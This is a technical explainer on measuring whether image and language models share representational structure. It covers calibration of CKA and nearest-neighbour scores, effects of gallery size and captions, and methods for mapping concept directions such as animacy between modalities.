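CKA is the cosine between the two tables of dot products, treating each table as one long vector. Rotating a space or rescaling it evenly doesn't change the result. CKA depends mostly on the directions along which the vectors vary most, so it can hide a difference that matters. In the earlier example, tools, animals and vehicles lie in a row in one space and in a triangle in the other. CKA for the three group centres is 0.95, even though a flat boundary can separate the animals from the tools and vehicles only in the triangle.

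Wide layers inflate CKA because of the diagonal of these tables, which holds each item's dot product with itself. Take two unrelated models, each with d independent coordinates of variance 1. An item's dot product with itself is about d in both models. Its dot product with any other item averages zero and has a typical size of √d. In the numerator, the n diagonal entries add up to about nd², while the other products cancel out on average. The denominator is about nd² + n²d, so

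CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

When d is much smaller than n, this is close to d/n, the order of magnitude that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives. With 1,024 items, unrelated layers would score 0.11 if they had 128 coordinates and 0.89 if they had 8,192.

Larger language models usually have wider layers, so their CKA with an image model tends to rise even if nothing else changes. With an image model of 768 coordinates, the chance value would be 0.57 for a language model of 3,200 coordinates and 0.62 for one of 8,192. Real coordinates are correlated, which lowers these values but doesn't remove the effect. In a test of image-model pairs from the same family, all on the same 1,024 pictures, the critical value had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined width of the two layers. The mutual score's chance value doesn't depend on width.

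### Searching many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they often try every combination and report the highest score. An image model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 give 384 combinations. If the scores expected by chance were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so chance inflates the highest score by less than this, but comparing deeper models still gives more opportunities for a high score.

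Every shuffle has to repeat the whole search. The researcher applies one random pairing to all layers, computes all 384 scores, and keeps the highest. Two hundred of these maxima then give a critical value for the real maximum. The pairing has to be the same for all layers so that the shuffled scores are correlated, as the real ones are. Calibrating each combination separately isn't enough, because with α = 0.05, about 19 of 384 unrelated combinations would exceed their own critical values, and the researcher would report the best of them.

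### What survives calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied this procedure to the setting in which Huh and colleagues had found convergence. It used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions and combined 12 language models with 17 image models, which makes 204 pairs. For each pair it took the highest score over all layers. It then correlated the scores with the capability of the language models, before and after calibration:

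| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (omits the diagonal) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

CKA was above chance for all 204 pairs, so the two modalities do share some global structure, but the increase in CKA with capability weakened. The 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models, so the remaining correlation of 0.45 isn't enough to tell whether a weaker trend exists.

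Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself can remove a real trend, because the chance level of CKA differs between layers and the shuffled search returns the highest one. In an invented example, the best combination of layers has a CKA of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.20. Another combination never scores above 0.60 but has a chance level of 0.50, because its vectors vary along more directions. The critical value for the search is then about 0.50, and the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. In a larger model, the best combination is the same, but the other one has a chance level of 0.58. The calibrated score falls to about 0.05, even though the best combination agrees as much as before.

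In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The calibrated trend was still negative when they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the model or at the end. LLaMA-1 has only four sizes, so the exact figures mean little, but the objection is strong. The result for unbiased CKA also supports it. That measure omits the diagonal, so calibration has little width inflation to remove, yet it lowered the trend more than it did for ordinary CKA. The p-value from the shuffled search is still a valid test of whether two models agree at all, but the calibrated score is less reliable for comparing models of different sizes.

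*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also reports that models agree on which items are close, but not on how close they are. The evidence comes from a version of CKA that replaces dot products with exp(−distance²/2σ²), which gives near neighbours more weight when σ is small. With σ = 0.1, agreement was at chance for most pairs of models. But this setting may be too narrow to detect agreement. On the Wikipedia set, Koepke and colleagues found that a picture's vector in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, had an average cosine of 0.80 with its nearest neighbour. For vectors of length one, that is a squared distance of 0.4, so the neighbour's weight would be exp(−0.4/0.02), or about two billionths. That would leave almost nothing to compare except each picture's similarity to itself. With σ = 0.5, the same neighbour would get a weight of 0.45, and agreement did appear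 at that setting.

### A denser gallery

Shuffling tests whether two models agree more than unrelated models would. It doesn't show at what level of detail they agree. For instance, take two models that share ten equal categories and otherwise arrange items independently. Each item's neighbours then all come from its own category but are a random selection from it, so the mutual score is k/(n/10 − 1):

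| Items in the gallery | Score with k = 10 | Score with k = n/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| 15,000,000 | 0.000007 | 0.100 |

With 1,000 items, these models score ten times the chance value, and the agreement would easily be significant in a shuffle test. Enlarging the gallery while keeping k at 10 reveals that they share nothing within the categories. If k grows with the gallery, the score stays the same.

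Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and added up to a million other Wikipedia items to the gallery. In a further test, they used a gallery of 15 million captioned web images. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 items to 0.008 on the 15 million, and the score with k = 1 fell from 0.058 to 0.001. With k = n/100, the score stayed about the same. Pairing text with audio and with video gave the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

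The comparison with pairs of models of the same modality is the most important part of the experiment, because it tests whether the fall would happen to any two models. In a dense gallery, many items are almost equally close to a query, so small differences between models can change which ones count as nearest neighbours. As the gallery grew to a million items, the score with k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLlama models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models. Agreement is easier for models from one family, since they share their training recipe. But the score for DINOv2 and the image side of CLIP, which don't share one, also fell far less than the score for image and text. Same-modality scores fell by at most half, while the cross-modal score with k = 1 fell about fiftyfold.

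Koepke and colleagues also checked other explanations for the fall. It persisted when they chose the best layers again for each gallery size, when they used larger models or models from other families, and when they replaced the Wikipedia captions with generated descriptions of about 500 words, although the longer text raised the scores overall. Subtracting the chance value changed the scores by less than 0.01.

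Even with 15 million items, the models agree on more than a dozen categories. If two models share c groups of equal size and nothing else, the mutual score is about kc/n. For k = 10, a score of 0.135 with 1,024 items therefore corresponds to about 14 groups, and a score of 0.008 with 15 million items corresponds to about 12,000. The second score is also about 12,000 times the chance value. Some of this agreement is trivial, because copies are each other's neighbours in any model. Koepke and colleagues removed duplicate pictures and captions before the search, but they report that most of the matches they inspected in the largest galleries were near-duplicates the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. The estimate of 12,000 groups is therefore probably too high.

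The denser gallery also affects the claim that better language models agree more with image models. With a million items, this trend disappears for k = 10 and returns for k = n/100. Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 items and tested 36 more recent language models. They fitted a line to Huh and colleagues' models and used it to predict the recent models' mutual scores from their benchmark results. The line still had some predictive value for two ordinary language-modelling benchmarks, but for four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks it did worse than guessing the recent models' average score for each of them. The image model was always a version of DINOv2, which could limit how far agreement rises. Koepke and colleagues found no continuing trend with calibrated global measures either, but they calibrated the maximum over all layers, so Shi and colleagues' objection applies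 here too.

### Same-modality ceilings on ImageNet

To locate the disagreement, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, where every picture has one of 1,000 class labels. They had Gemini, a model that takes images and text, write captions of various lengths. They used both CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. Unlike CKA, RSA gives the order of two similar distances as much weight as the order of two very different ones.

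As a ceiling they took the agreement between good models of the same modality. On RSA, image models from one family agreed at about 0.95, and DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 at about 0.82. Pairs of an image model and a language model came closer to the ceiling on some measures than on others:

| What the measure compares | Image-text agreement |
|---|---|
| CKA, all pictures | 83–92% of the ceiling for image models |
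| RSA, all pictures | 51–58% of the ceiling |
| RSA, pictures inside one class | 77–85% of the ceiling |
| RSA, averages of whole classes | 0.79, against 0.94 for the weakest pair of image models |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share a coarse layout and organise the details differently. The table alone gives mixed support for this. The score in the last row is 84% of the score for the weakest image pair, so agreement inside classes is about as close to its ceiling as agreement between classes is. The ceilings may differ, though, and a low ceiling inside classes would make a modest score look good.

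Koepke and colleagues got clearer evidence by keeping only the few directions along which each model's vectors vary most, recomputing RSA, and then adding the other directions back. Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLlama peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Agreement between models of the same modality fell by at most 0.02. The extra directions are not just noise, because each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising as they were added. Across 12 language models, the loss was 0.10 to 0.25 for single pictures but only 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages, so much of the disagreement lies in how the models arrange pictures of the same class. CKA hardly falls because the three directions carry 80% of its weight.

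Animacy could well be one of these directions, since ImageNet contains many animals. But the directions come from the variance of the vectors and have no labels, so someone would still have to test this with a concept direction.

Agreement rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words and then levelled off, although the longest captions had over 1,000. On the Wikipedia set, replacing the original captions with long ones raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. The original captions are so brief that even two language models from different families agreed at only 0.75 on them, compared with at least 0.92 on the generated ones. Cross-modal scores based on the original captions, including those in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, therefore understate how much the models can agree.

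Koepke and colleagues take the levelling-off as a sign that the two kinds of model organise information differently, rather than that the text lacks it. Averaging the vectors of several hundred tokens may also cause the levelling-off by blurring the details that a longer caption adds. Two language models could still agree closely on such averages, so the high ceiling for text doesn't rule out this explanation.

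### Several captions for one picture

The neighbour test assumes that pictures and captions match one-to-one, but a picture can have many fitting captions, and a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many pictures. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to 12 generated pictures per caption and up to 11 generated captions per picture, and added them one at a time. With k = 10, the mutual score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

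This happens because related items crowd out the others. If 12 pictures share a caption, each picture's ten nearest neighbours can all come from the other 11. The caption's own list can't contain the caption itself, so it consists of ten captions of other pictures. The lists then have no items in common, even if both models organise their items sensibly. CKA and RSA stayed almost constant on the same vectors, so the fall in this experiment is a fault of the measure, not evidence that the models disagree.

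In another version, the researchers counted everything within a fixed radius of each query as a neighbour and treated siblings as one item. This version's score stayed stable as they added pictures or captions.

Averaging several captions of a picture can even increase agreement. In *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used ridge regression to predict the vectors of one modality from those of the other, and tested the predictions on held-out items. The predictions improved as the number of captions averaged per picture, or of generated pictures averaged per caption, rose to five. They see this improvement as a sign of a shared core of meaning.

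This improvement doesn't contradict the fall in the mutual score, because averaging restores a one-to-one pairing and the regression doesn't use neighbours. A simpler explanation for it is that averaging removes much of each caption's individual wording, which no picture could predict. That would improve predictions whether the shared part was broad or detailed.

He and colleagues also tested two generated pictures for the same prompt and found better predictions for the pictures people preferred. This suggests the agreement depends on more than the general topic. But people may prefer a picture because it shows more of what the prompt mentions, which would be enough to produce the difference.

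### Shared neighbours or shared categories

The main dispute is whether the agreement that remains on 1,024 items after calibration is local. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls it local because it concerns each item's ten nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten out of 1,024 is about 1% of the gallery, which is a broad neighbourhood. They think the local agreement that remained after calibration and the global agreement that seemed to disappear are the same coarse overlap, measured in two ways.

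Calibration rules out chance, layer width and the search over layers as explanations for the agreement, but it can't show that the agreement is fine-grained, since the models with ten shared categories would also pass. The paper tried larger values of k but no larger gallery, so k = 10 out of 1,024 is the finest scale it tested. The tests with denser galleries are better evidence about fine-grained agreement, and they show that image and text models agree much less about the closest items than models of the same modality do.

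Shi and colleagues object that the fall in the score is at least partly an effect of scale. When k is fixed, a larger gallery shrinks each neighbourhood, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. They confirm that the score is nearly stable when k/n stays the same. Koepke and colleagues describe the effect in much the same way, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much to conclude from it.

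A conjecture by Shi and colleagues could help interpret the fall. As the gallery grows without limit and k stays fixed, they expect the score to approach 1 if the two spaces differ only by a local rescaling of distances, and some value between 0 and 1 for other smooth relations. They expect it to approach 0 if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. For example, an image model might separate two photographs of a dog in different poses, while a language model places their nearly identical captions close together. The cross-modal scores look like this last case and the same-modality scores like one of the others, but the conjecture is unproven, and it describes a limit that a gallery of 15 million items may not approximate well.

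A stable score with k = n/100 doesn't prove that the models share categories in the ordinary sense, either. Two models would also produce a stable score if they arranged items along the same gradual scales, such as size or animacy, and differed only in small details. To tell shared categories from shared scales, researchers need category labels, which let them, for example, shuffle the pairing within each category.

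If Shi and colleagues are right that calibration can hide a trend in CKA, there is less contrast between local and global agreement to explain, which favours Koepke and colleagues' reading. "Shared coarse structure" is currently the safer description, as long as "coarse" means about 1% of the gallery and not a handful of categories. The lack of fine agreement isn't a problem for animacy, which divides the whole gallery in two, but it matters more for a claim that both models separate red apples from green ones.

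*Structure over Geometry*, a 2026 study by You and colleagues, proposes measuring global structure by comparing models' minimum spanning trees, which connect all items using the shortest possible total length of links. It finds that models converge on these trees as well as on neighbour lists. Shi and colleagues show that every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the image-text pairs they tested, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the measure mostly repeats the mutual score with k = 1.

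### Choosing k, the gallery and the baseline

A mutual score should come with k, n and the chance value k/(n − 1), preferably for several values of k. This matters even more for short lists of concepts than for millions of captions, because k is a larger share of the list. With 100 animals, 100 objects and k = 10, two models that share only the division into animals and objects would score about 10/99 ≈ 0.10, twice the chance value of 10/199 ≈ 0.05. With 20 categories of 11 concepts each and k = 10, two models that share only the categories would get a perfect score, because every neighbour list would contain the other ten members of the category. Testing for agreement inside categories requires a k well below the size of the smallest category.

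If more items are available, researchers can enlarge the gallery in steps while keeping the same queries, as Koepke and colleagues did in their later experiments. If the queries changed too, the average would change partly because it covered different items. Koepke and colleagues also prepared all vectors once, rather than centring or clipping them again at each step, so that only the number of candidates changed. Researchers have to remove near-duplicates first and treat repeated pictures of one concept as they do for neighbour purity.

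A researcher who has chosen the layers on separate items only needs to shuffle the pairing for that one combination of layers. If the search and the test have to use the same items, the researcher must repeat the search for every shuffle. The resulting p-value is evidence about whether there is any agreement, but a comparison between models of different sizes should report the raw score and the chance level at the chosen layers alongside the calibrated score.

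To estimate a ceiling, researchers should run the same items through at least two image models and two language models, including pairs from different families. They should report both the raw score and the ceiling, because readers can't tell from a percentage of the ceiling alone whether the ceiling is low. They should also report the length and source of the captions, because a low score on three-word captions may be due more to the captions than to the models.

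## Carrying an axis from one modality to the other

Suppose a researcher has an animacy direction for an image model and another for a text model, and both have passed the checks described so far. The researcher can't compare the two directions by computing their cosine. Often the vectors have different numbers of coordinates, for example 2,048 in the image model and 4,096 in the text model, so the cosine is undefined. Even when the numbers match, the cosine is meaningless because each model's coordinates are an arbitrary result of its training.

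In the toy models from the first section, the animacy direction is (1, 0) in both spaces, so the cosine is 1. If we rotate the text space by 90 degrees, which need not change the model's output, the text direction becomes (0, 1) and the cosine falls to 0. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. Two separately trained models would therefore probably have a cosine close to 0 even if they represented animacy in exactly the same way.

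Researchers can get around this by comparing how the same items score on the two directions, fitting a map from one space to the other, or trying to match the spaces without knowing which items correspond.

### Correlating scores

Comparing scores requires a list of items that exist in both modalities and that nobody used to fit either direction. If xᵢ is the image vector of item i and yᵢ its text vector, the researcher computes

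sᵢ = u · xᵢ and tᵢ = w · yᵢ,

where u is the image direction and w the text direction, and then correlates s with t. Each score is a single number, so it no longer matters how many dimensions the spaces have or how they are oriented.

Classifier normals suit this test better than mean differences. As shown earlier, multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix doesn't change the scores along a normal, but it generally changes the scores along a mean difference unless the matrix is a rotation or reflection.

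A high correlation between the two models' scores can come entirely from the difference between animals and objects. Suppose each model gives animals a score of +1 and objects a score of −1, plus noise of variance 0.25 that is independent in the two models. With equal groups, the covariance is 1 and each variance is 1.25, so the correlation is 0.8. Among the animals alone, it is zero. The 0.8 therefore shows only that both models separate animals from objects, which was already clear from the accuracy of the two classifiers.

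The correlation within each group is more informative. If it is positive among the animals, the models share something finer than the difference between the groups. Both may score a dog as more animate than a clam, or both sets of scores may reflect size. Sampling error in the directions limits how high this correlation can be. If scores from two image directions fitted on different examples correlate at 0.7 within the group, and scores from two such text directions correlate at 0.8, the correlation between image and text scores is unlikely to exceed √(0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.75.

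A near-perfect correlation doesn't show that a map between the spaces would carry the axis across. In the toy models, dog, snake, chair and teddy bear score 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the image space and 2, 2, −1 and −2 in the text space, a correlation of 0.98, but the linear map fitted on dog and chair sends snake to the object side. The animacy labels determined each direction separately, so the scores can agree no matter how the axis relates to the rest of each space.

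### Fitting a map on paired concepts

To test that relation, a researcher collects concepts with both a picture and a word, and fits a matrix W that predicts the text vector from the image vector. Let X hold the centred image vectors, one concept per row, and let Y hold the centred text vectors in the same order. Ridge regression minimises

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ sets how strongly the method penalises large ones. The solution is

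W = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same squared error without the penalty, but only allows matrices that preserve lengths and angles. Its solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. If YᵀX = UΣVᵀ is this factorisation, with the stretch in Σ, the best orthogonal matrix is

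R = UVᵀ.

The method therefore keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch. This is a disadvantage if the text space is a stretched version of the image space, but it leaves less freedom to fit chance patterns in the sample. A ridge map between two 1,024-dimensional spaces has 1,048,576 parameters, while an orthogonal map has 523,776 degrees of freedom. Both can still overfit, and the next section describes controls for this. Orthogonal Procrustes also requires both spaces to have the same number of dimensions, so researchers often reduce the larger one with principal component analysis first.

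Suppose there are 1,000 paired concepts. The researcher fits W on 800 of them without using the animacy labels, computes the animacy direction from the images of the same 800, and uses W to map it into the text space. The researcher then uses the mapped direction to classify the words for the other 200 concepts. For comparison, the researcher also fits an animacy direction directly on the 800 words. If the direct one classifies 95% of the 200 new words correctly and the mapped one 86%, and chance is 50%, then the mapped direction achieves 36 of the 45 points above chance, or 80%.

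The carried and native directions now lie in the same space, so the researcher can also compute the cosine between them. This cosine needs the same kind of baseline, because even two directions fitted in one model from different samples often have a cosine no higher than 0.4.

### Mean differences move forward, classifier normals move backward

Carrying a direction across takes a different calculation for each kind of vector. Suppose y = Wx holds exactly, and let p be the mean difference between animals and objects in the image space. The average of the animals' text vectors is then Wμ₊ and that of the objects is Wμ₋, so the mean difference in the text space is

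Wμ₊ − Wμ₋ = Wp.

A mean difference therefore moves forward through the map, just as the items do.

A classifier normal is a rule for scoring vectors. If w is the text normal, the score of a mapped image is

w · y = w · (Wx) = (Wᵀw) · x.

Scoring the mapped image with w thus gives the same result as scoring the original image with Wᵀw, so Wᵀ maps a normal w in the text space to the normal Wᵀw in the image space. To map an image normal u to the text space, we solve Wᵀw = u, which gives w = (Wᵀ)⁻¹u if W has an inverse.

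The forward rules for the two kinds of vector, Wu and (Wᵀ)⁻¹u, give the same direction for every u only if W is orthogonal up to scale, meaning that WᵀW is a multiple of the identity matrix.

Take W = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. If the text normal is (1, 1), a mapped image scores 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, so the corresponding image normal is (2, 0.5). A researcher who treats this image normal like a mean difference and multiplies it by W gets (4, 0.25). The cosine with the right answer, (1, 1), is

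4.25/(√16.0625 × √2) = 0.75,

an angle of about 41 degrees. A text item at (−1, 3) scores 2 with the right normal but −3.25 with the wrong one, so it moves from the animal side to the object side.

Multiplying the normal by W instead of (Wᵀ)⁻¹ can give a worse result than using a cruder map such as Procrustes. If the image coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Procrustes ignores the stretch and returns the identity matrix. This leaves the image normal (2, 0.5) unchanged, and its cosine with the correct normal, (1, 1), is 0.86. In two dimensions, multiplying by W cannot bring that cosine below about 0.71, however strong the stretch, but with 1,000 equally weighted coordinates the cosine can fall to about 0.03.

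In practice, the map usually includes an offset, y = Wx + b. The offset cancels out of the mean difference, but it changes the classifier's threshold by w · b. Without that adjustment, the classifier can put every item on the same side even when its direction is correct.

Real maps are also inexact. If r is the part of a text vector that the map fails to predict, the text mean difference is

Wp + (r̄₊ − r̄₋),

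where r̄₊ and r̄₋ are the average errors for animals and objects. The term in brackets is the part of the text model's animacy axis that the map could not predict from the pictures. It could include differences in how people use words for animals that no photograph shows.

Image and text spaces usually have different dimensions, so W has no inverse. A practical solution is to fit a second map, x = Vy, from text to images and carry the image normal u across as Vᵀu. This amounts to moving the text items into the image space and applying the image classifier there. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used both rules between smaller and larger language models from the same family. They fitted a map in each direction, with a penalty for failing to undo each other.

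Chen and colleagues used the maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Each learned feature has one set of weights that detects it and one direction that writes it back into the activations. They transferred the detection weights with the reverse map and the writing directions with the forward map. A classifier trained on a 70-million-parameter model was about as accurate on the mapped activations of a 160-million-parameter model as a classifier trained on the larger model. Steering vectors for the language of a reply, computed as mean differences, transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. These models shared training data and modality, so the results mainly show that these transfer rules work when two spaces are similar.

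### Finding words for pictures

In an early large test of such maps between images and text, Li and colleagues compared 14 vision models from three families (ResNet, SegFormer and MAE) with 14 language models from four (BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2). These language models are now several generations old. The concepts came from ImageNet-21K, a set of labelled pictures, and the main test excluded every class in ImageNet-1K, the smaller set that the vision models had trained on. The researchers fitted a Procrustes map on 70% of the concepts, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

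Their measure, precision at k, is the share of held-out concepts whose name is among the k words nearest to the mapped image vector. For k = 100, the best pairs of models reached 64%, while picking 100 of the 79,059 words at random would give 0.15%. A map fitted after shuffling the word vectors reached 0.11%. Li and colleagues also tested whether the match could come from common words simply pairing with commonly pictured objects. They replaced each word's vector with just its length and frequency, and precision was 0.61%.

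Some concepts were much easier to match than others. These are the results for the largest ResNet with OPT-30B:

| Property of the concept or word | Correct word among the nearest 100 |
|---|---|
| Pictures similar to each other / varied | 70.5% / 58.4% |
| Word used in similar contexts / varied | 67.6% / 43.7% |
| One meaning / four or more | 57.2% / 25.4% |
| Rare word / among the 10,000 most common | 64.0% / 24.7% |

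The first two rows measure dispersion, which is the average cosine distance between a concept's image vectors, or between its word's vectors in different sentences. The effect of image dispersion was less consistent for SegFormer. Rare words have an advantage even though a model has seen fewer examples of them, perhaps because common words tend to have more meanings (polysemy), so the effects of frequency and polysemy are probably not independent. Averaging over all uses of "crane" gives a vector somewhere between a bird and a machine, so a word like this would also be a poor choice for testing an animacy axis.

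Maps fitted on nouns alone also worked for adjectives and verbs, placing the correct word among the nearest 100 for 57% of adjectives and 61% of verbs. But this test used only 1,690 candidate words, so chance was about 6%. On the main set, as few as 297 pairs of vectors gave results well above chance. Agreement rose steadily with the size of the language model, though Koepke and colleagues later failed to find this trend when they compared newer models using neighbour scores.

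Precision at k measures whether individual concepts are mapped close to their names. Li and colleagues did not map a labelled axis from one modality to the other, but their neighbour lists suggest that the mapping would often preserve a broad axis. For pictures of a carabiner (a metal clip for ropes), the nearest words included "clamp", "wrench" and "screwdriver", so a map can miss the exact word and still place the pictures among inanimate things.

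### Concept vectors from a text prompt

Building a CAV for "in a tree" normally requires collecting pictures of things in trees. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues avoid this by using CLIP, whose image and text vectors share one space. They pass the same ImageNet pictures through CLIP's image encoder and another vision model, then fit a linear map with an offset from the other model's vectors to CLIP's. CLIP's text encoder turns a prompt such as "a photo of an object in a tree" into a vector, and the cosine between this vector and a picture's mapped vector measures how well the concept fits the picture.

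The backward rule explains why this produces a CAV. If t is the text vector and W the linear part of the map, the dot product t · (Wx) equals (Wᵀt) · x, so Wᵀt is a direction in the original vision model's space. (The cosine also divides by the length of the mapped vector, which can change the ranking of pictures.)

The directions were fairly accurate. Vision models trained without labels sorted ImageNet pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, using only text vectors for the category names. On RIVAL10, a set of pictures labelled for 28 attributes, Moayeri and colleagues found that the probability of a picture with an attribute scoring higher than one without it was 0.8 on average across the attributes, where 0.5 is chance.

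They also tried mapping CLIP's text vectors into the vision model's space and found this less effective, plausibly because the map was fitted on CLIP's image vectors. CLIP's text vectors lie in a different region, so the map has to extrapolate. It also maps the text vector as if it were an item, although the method uses it as a scoring rule.

*Text2Concept* gives little evidence that separately trained image and text models share axes, because its fitted map connects two image models and the connection between images and text comes from CLIP's training on captioned pictures. The method is still useful for testing many concepts quickly in a vision model.

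### The case against any linear map

In their ICLR 2026 paper *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue that no linear transform aligns the image and text representations they tested, because images and text carry different information. They present the argument in more detail in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026).

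Their theory gives exact conditions for a map. Let vᵢ be the vectors of some concepts in one space and wᵢ those of the same concepts in the other. A linear map that sends every vᵢ to wᵢ exists if and only if, for all numbers aᵢ,

Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ = 0.

For example, if zebra equals horse plus stripes in the first space, the same must hold in the second. Analogies are relations of this kind, so if king − queen = man − woman in the first space, it must also hold in the second. If the map also preserves lengths and angles, all dot products between concepts must be the same in both spaces.

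Gideoni and colleagues tested both conditions. On captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, the typical difference between the cosine of two images and the cosine of their captions was 3.3 times as large as the difference between the cosines two text models gave. The difference between two image models was only 1.3 times as large as that between two text models. They also collected pictures for 746 concepts that appear in 15,455 word analogies. Every text model placed the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, but no vision model did so more than 45% of the time.

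These results don't justify the claim about every linear map. Different cosines rule out only maps that preserve lengths and angles. In the analogy test, some relations held in text but not in images, which counts against a map from text to images. But a map from images to text only has to preserve relations that hold among the images. In the paper's example of this asymmetry, no linear map sends the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 to (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2), but dropping the second coordinate maps the pairs back to the numbers.

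The theorem also concerns exact relations, while real analogies hold only approximately. In a space with 768 or more coordinates, 746 concept vectors usually have no exact linear relation, so a linear map can send them to any set of text vectors, including the wrong ones. Testing the map on concepts left out of the fitting is therefore more informative.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested this, and the evidence here is stronger. They trained systems that connect an image classifier to a language model, after removing every captioned picture they could find of certain objects, such as zebras, bananas and umbrellas. Each original model could recognise or describe these objects on its own.

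| System | Objects left out | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Captioning, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages show how often the system named the object correctly. More complex adapters between the two small captioning models didn't help and reached at most 2.2%. The larger model did better, but Gideoni and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some pictures of the objects.

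This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, whose best maps put only about one concept in twenty closest to exactly the right word. Both studies suggest that a map rarely identifies a new concept by name, but broader properties may survive. The larger system called one zebra a giraffe, another a "black and white striped giraffe", and a pair of bananas "two peeled oranges". These names were wrong, but it still gave the zebras the names of animals and the bananas the name of a fruit. A few examples can't establish that the animacy axis transfers, but they show why failure to name a concept is weak evidence against transfer.

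Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, report a more positive result for broad categories. They kept an image model and a language model fixed, trained only the map between them, and gradually removed training examples that named the category of the pictured object, such as "animal" for a dog. The combined system could still name the category even after they removed all such examples. But the map may only have needed to identify the dog, since the language model already encodes that dogs are animals. To test whether animacy itself transfers, the researchers would also have to remove the pictures of dogs from the training data.

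### Matching spaces without pairs

Every map so far needed someone to specify which picture goes with which word. If the two spaces have similar enough shapes, it may be possible to find the pairs from the geometry alone. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, treat this as a quadratic assignment problem. One version of the problem is to find the pairing π that maximises

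Σᵢⱼ G_X(i, j) G_Y(π(i), π(j)),

where G_X and G_Y are the tables of similarities within each space. Ten concepts have 3,628,800 possible pairings and 100 have about 10¹⁵⁸, so for larger sets an algorithm can't try them all. Schnaus and colleagues found better-than-chance matches for many sets of concepts, but they also developed a way to select sets that are likely to match, so their successes don't represent concepts in general.

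The best geometric match can also be wrong. In the toy models, swapping the two coordinates moves the four image points exactly onto the four text points, so a blind search would find a perfect match. That match would pair the picture of the snake with the words "teddy bear".

Li and colleagues tried several methods that don't use paired data, and all of them failed. They suspected that enough random restarts might solve the problem. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) show that restarts alone are often not enough. They used a method that alternates between pairing each image with a text under the current map and fitting a new Procrustes map to those pairs. Even with 30 restarts per case, it failed in 68 of 105 cases, which covered every combination of seven vision encoders, three text encoders and five random seeds.

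Yin and colleagues then combined the seven image spaces into one and the three text spaces into another. This step needs no captions, because every vision encoder processes the same images and every text encoder the same texts. They fitted a single map between the two combined spaces, and it worked in all 105 cases. The combined spaces were also more alike than any pair of single image and text encoders, with a CKA of 0.73 compared with 0.48 to 0.68.

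Here "worked" means that, on average, less than 5% of texts ranked above an image's true caption. The average was about 1%, which among 40,000 captions would put about 400 ahead of the right one. So the shared geometry is enough to find the right region of the text space without any pairs, but usually not the right caption. This is promising for testing semantic axes because it doesn't require choosing paired concepts that might favour animacy. Nobody seems to have carried an animacy direction through such a map yet, and the snake example is a reason to check the resulting direction on labelled concepts.

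### Separate regions in jointly trained models

CLIP and similar models put images and text in one space, so the cosine between an image direction and a text direction is meaningful. But image vectors and text vectors occupy the separate cones mentioned earlier, an effect called the modality gap, so a picture of a dog is typically closer to a picture of a car than to the caption "a dog".

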